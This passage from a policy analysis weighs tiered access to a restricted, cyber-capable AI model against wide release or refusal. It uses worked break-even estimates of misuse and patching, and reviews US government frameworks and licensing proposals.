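Any of these inputs could change the answer, but the number of fixes matters most. Varying it across its range changes the break-even rate by a factor of more than 160, compared with a factor of four for the open-weight gap. Developers can also improve this input most easily, by paying for repairs as well as searches. Choosing which flaws to repair first would help too. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told Todd that a flaw in an exposed critical system is very different from one behind effective isolation. If members repaired the exposed flaws first and each fix prevented twice as many attacks, the break-even rate would double to 0.3 percent.

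Confirming that misuse is below 0.15 percent would be hard. To be reasonably confident, auditors would need to check about 1,600 of the 5,000 accounts and find no misuse.

An average of 20 attacks per misused account could also be too low if it leaves out rare disasters. Suppose one misused account in 1,000 shut down a power grid, doing as much damage as 100,000 ordinary attacks. The average harm would rise from 20 to 120 attacks per misused account, and the break-even rate would fall to 0.025 percent, or about one account. This is a good reason to keep work on critical systems in a separate, much smaller tier.

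### Why the first users matter more than the later ones

Access tiers that reduce attacks overall may still admit too many people. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 accounts belong to people who maintain widely used software, and these people make 300 of the 500 monthly fixes. Over three months, their fixes prevent 90 attacks, while misuse of their accounts, at a rate of 0.1 percent, causes about ten.

Admitting the other 4,500 accounts would prevent 60 attacks and cause 90, a net increase of 30. The developer should start with the maintainers and admit the rest only if it can lower their misuse rate below 0.067 percent or help them fix more.

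This reasoning favours large software companies and omits some of what smaller defenders do. A hospital's security team may never fix a flaw in a product, but it could use the model to analyse an attack and restore its systems. The lower tier would suit that team. An evaluator would need to count avoided losses as well as fixes when estimating the benefit.

### The case for wide release

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access gains little time, since open-weight models are only six to nine months behind, and that companies and officials waste that time if they spend it controlling access. It argues that governments should instead make systems harder to attack and speed up repairs. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control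 over models. It warns that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* adds that restrictions stop unselected defenders from using the model to scan their own code now. So many organisations need to defend themselves that any selection will leave some out. Attackers have other options, such as stolen accounts and open-weight models, while a small firm that follows the rules goes without.

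In the worked case, this argument depends on how many extra attacks each misused account enables. If the figure is below about 1.3, releasing the model to everyone leads to fewer attacks than tiered access. The figure could be that low for a model only slightly more capable than the alternatives, particularly if most attackers are content with known weaknesses and cheap tools, as British officials reported in November. It is much less likely to be that low for a model that can do something no downloadable model can.

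### The case for tight restriction

A misused account can cause harm immediately, while patches take months and may never reach many users. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that defenders already struggle to apply patches, that many systems stay unpatched for months or years, and that attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer barriers. On this view, finding flaws faster doesn't help much until organisations can install patches faster.

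Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Mythos Preview turned some Windows patches into working exploits within hours, so each fix may expose users who haven't installed it. If that exposure cut the attacks prevented per fix from 0.1 to 0.05, the tiers would prevent 75 attacks and cause 100, so refusal would be better.

Access is also hard to undo, because a developer can close an account but can't retrieve the exploits someone has already made with the model. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said that it didn't have safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos widely, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Its later public models in the same class block most cybersecurity work.

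This argument strongly supports starting with a small group and funding repairs before admitting more people. It supports refusing everyone less well, because refusal leaves the flaws in place for attackers to find when open-weight models catch up, and the maintainers in the example prevent nine times as many attacks as their accounts cause.

### The same choice for biology

Now suppose the model can give detailed help with dangerous pathogens. The figures below are all invented, and they count deaths instead of attacks:

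- The developer admits 200 scientists.
- The chance that any one account is misused is 0.01 percent, a tenth of the rate in the cyber case.
- One misuse in 100 leads to an outbreak that kills a million people.
- Faster work on vaccines and treatments saves 50 lives before open-weight models catch up.

The expected number of deaths from misuse is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 200. Refusing everyone is therefore better, even though the scientists are more trustworthy and far less numerous than the hackers. The break-even misuse rate is 0.0025 percent, or one account in 40,000. No audit of 200 accounts could show that misuse was that rare.

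If 20 of the scientists did most of the useful work and saved 40 lives, admitting only them would cause an expected 20 deaths. A very small tier could then be better than refusal. Its members might submit tasks for staff to run instead of using the model directly, which should lower the risk further.

The answer also depends on how much risk the developer will accept. In the 200-scientist case, the chance of an outbreak is about 1 in 5,000, so the scheme would almost certainly look like a success. The developer can't wait for evidence of harm before tightening the rules, as it could with hacking, because the first serious misuse might be catastrophic. It should require strong evidence of benefit before granting access, and refuse if nobody can provide it.

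### Terms to set before opening

A developer should publish the terms for a cyber tier before admitting anyone, while it has no results to defend.

The first is a baseline. For at least three months before opening access, the developer should record how many flaws the relevant maintainers fix and how many attacks use previously unknown flaws. Without the baseline count of fixes, nobody can tell how many later fixes are extra.

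It also needs a measure of misuse for each tier, such as the audit of owners' permission described earlier. Defining misuse in advance stops the developer from reclassifying awkward cases as research.

Outsiders should be able to check the result by drawing their own sample of accounts. In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an accord with President Trump that calls for an independent auditor to assess whether their safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but the auditor could reasonably report misuse in each tier. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) examines the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Access logs add a further risk because they may describe unfixed flaws, so auditors should read them on the developer's systems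 and take away only totals.

The break-even rate should determine when to narrow access. If monitoring catches about half of all misuse, four confirmed cases probably mean about eight in total, just above the break-even number. New admissions should therefore stop at the fourth confirmed case, and the most permissive tier should close if more follow. Admissions should also stop if there are fewer than about 330 extra fixes a month, and resume when repairs catch up. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion", which lets it act quickly but gives members and outsiders no way to tell when it should have acted.

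Cutting off all access at once can hurt defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the industry after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unless the model has leaked, the developer could cut off access for offensive work first and keep it open for incident response.

Finally, the developer should set a date for widening access, perhaps six months after launch. An independent laboratory could bring the date forward if it found an open-weight model that did the same work. To keep access restricted after that date, the developer would have to show that misuse of its model still made extra attacks possible. Rosenquist's *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted* suggests a related "N-1" approach based on restricting the latest models.

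### Who should choose the defenders?

AI companies now help decide which defenders are well equipped. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes this role as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. A security firm's advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now it also comes from access to models. AI companies also have a commercial interest in selective access, which lets them sell their most dangerous capabilities while appearing responsible.

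Small testing firms have the most obvious complaint, since Anthropic asks more of them than of accredited firms. Anthropic does have a lower tier that admits individuals and a free scanning service for open-source projects, and it has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. These measures help small defenders, but they don't give a small testing firm what its larger competitors have.

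OpenAI prefers broad, automated verification, and CyberScoop reports that the company is also wary of having too much influence over which industries take part. Broad verification answers the complaint about favouritism better than a hand-picked list does, although OpenAI still writes the criteria. The approach may also have helped OpenAI politically, since according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, it gave OpenAI a position that the Trump administration could prefer to Anthropic's.

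The American government can also cut off foreign users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the June order covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Some early users of Mythos kept access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* finds that they included American security firms but not a European agency, and attributes this to the export rule, not to any judgement about merit. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the government allowed a partial return in late June, it began with more than 100 companies and institutions, and the first were American.

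The government lifted the controls a few days later, and Anthropic says it intends to include overseas organisations in future expansions of Glasswing. But Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid still partly depends on Washington. The Stimson Center warns that countries in this position may turn to Chinese models. That would be displacement among defenders, and would reduce what American developers can monitor.

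### The White House framework

The US government had tried to influence access before the June order. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026).

An executive order of 2 June, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), then gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

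1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners.

The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could ease the shortage of repairs.

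Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

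Keeping the tests secret has a reasonable purpose, since attackers could learn from published tests which abilities matter, and developers could train for them. But secrecy also keeps a defender who is refused access from finding out whether the government influenced the decision, or on what grounds. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) raises concerns about fairness and the exclusion of open models, and suggests that federal leverage could make the voluntary review a standard that developers can't easily avoid.

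The 30-day review could also eliminate the benefit of the tiers in the worked case. If it delays admissions by a month, defenders have two months for repairs instead of three, and they prevent 100 attacks, as many as the misused accounts cause. A developer could avoid the delay by vetting applicants during the review.

### Licensing by an independent or public body

University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* says that in May the administration proposed going further than voluntary tests, with mandatory vetting before release modelled on the approval of new drugs. The June order ruled out using the framework for mandatory vetting.

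The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Google's proposal for a review body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. The proposal leaves open who would fund the body and whether developers could limit its access to their models. If the body depended on developers for funding and access, it would find it hard to refuse them.

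Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models face review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. The proposal seems a sensible compromise, though the threshold would need frequent updates as smaller models become more capable.

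These proposals mostly concern which models a developer may release, not which hospitals, testing firms or foreign agencies may use a restricted one. To govern access, an independent body could publish the entry criteria, check misuse rates and hear appeals, while developers handled routine applications and monitored accounts. Developers are better placed to run the daily checks because they hold the logs and can close an account within minutes. But they would have a conflict of interest in judging appeals from applicants who may compete with their own security products or with their largest customers.
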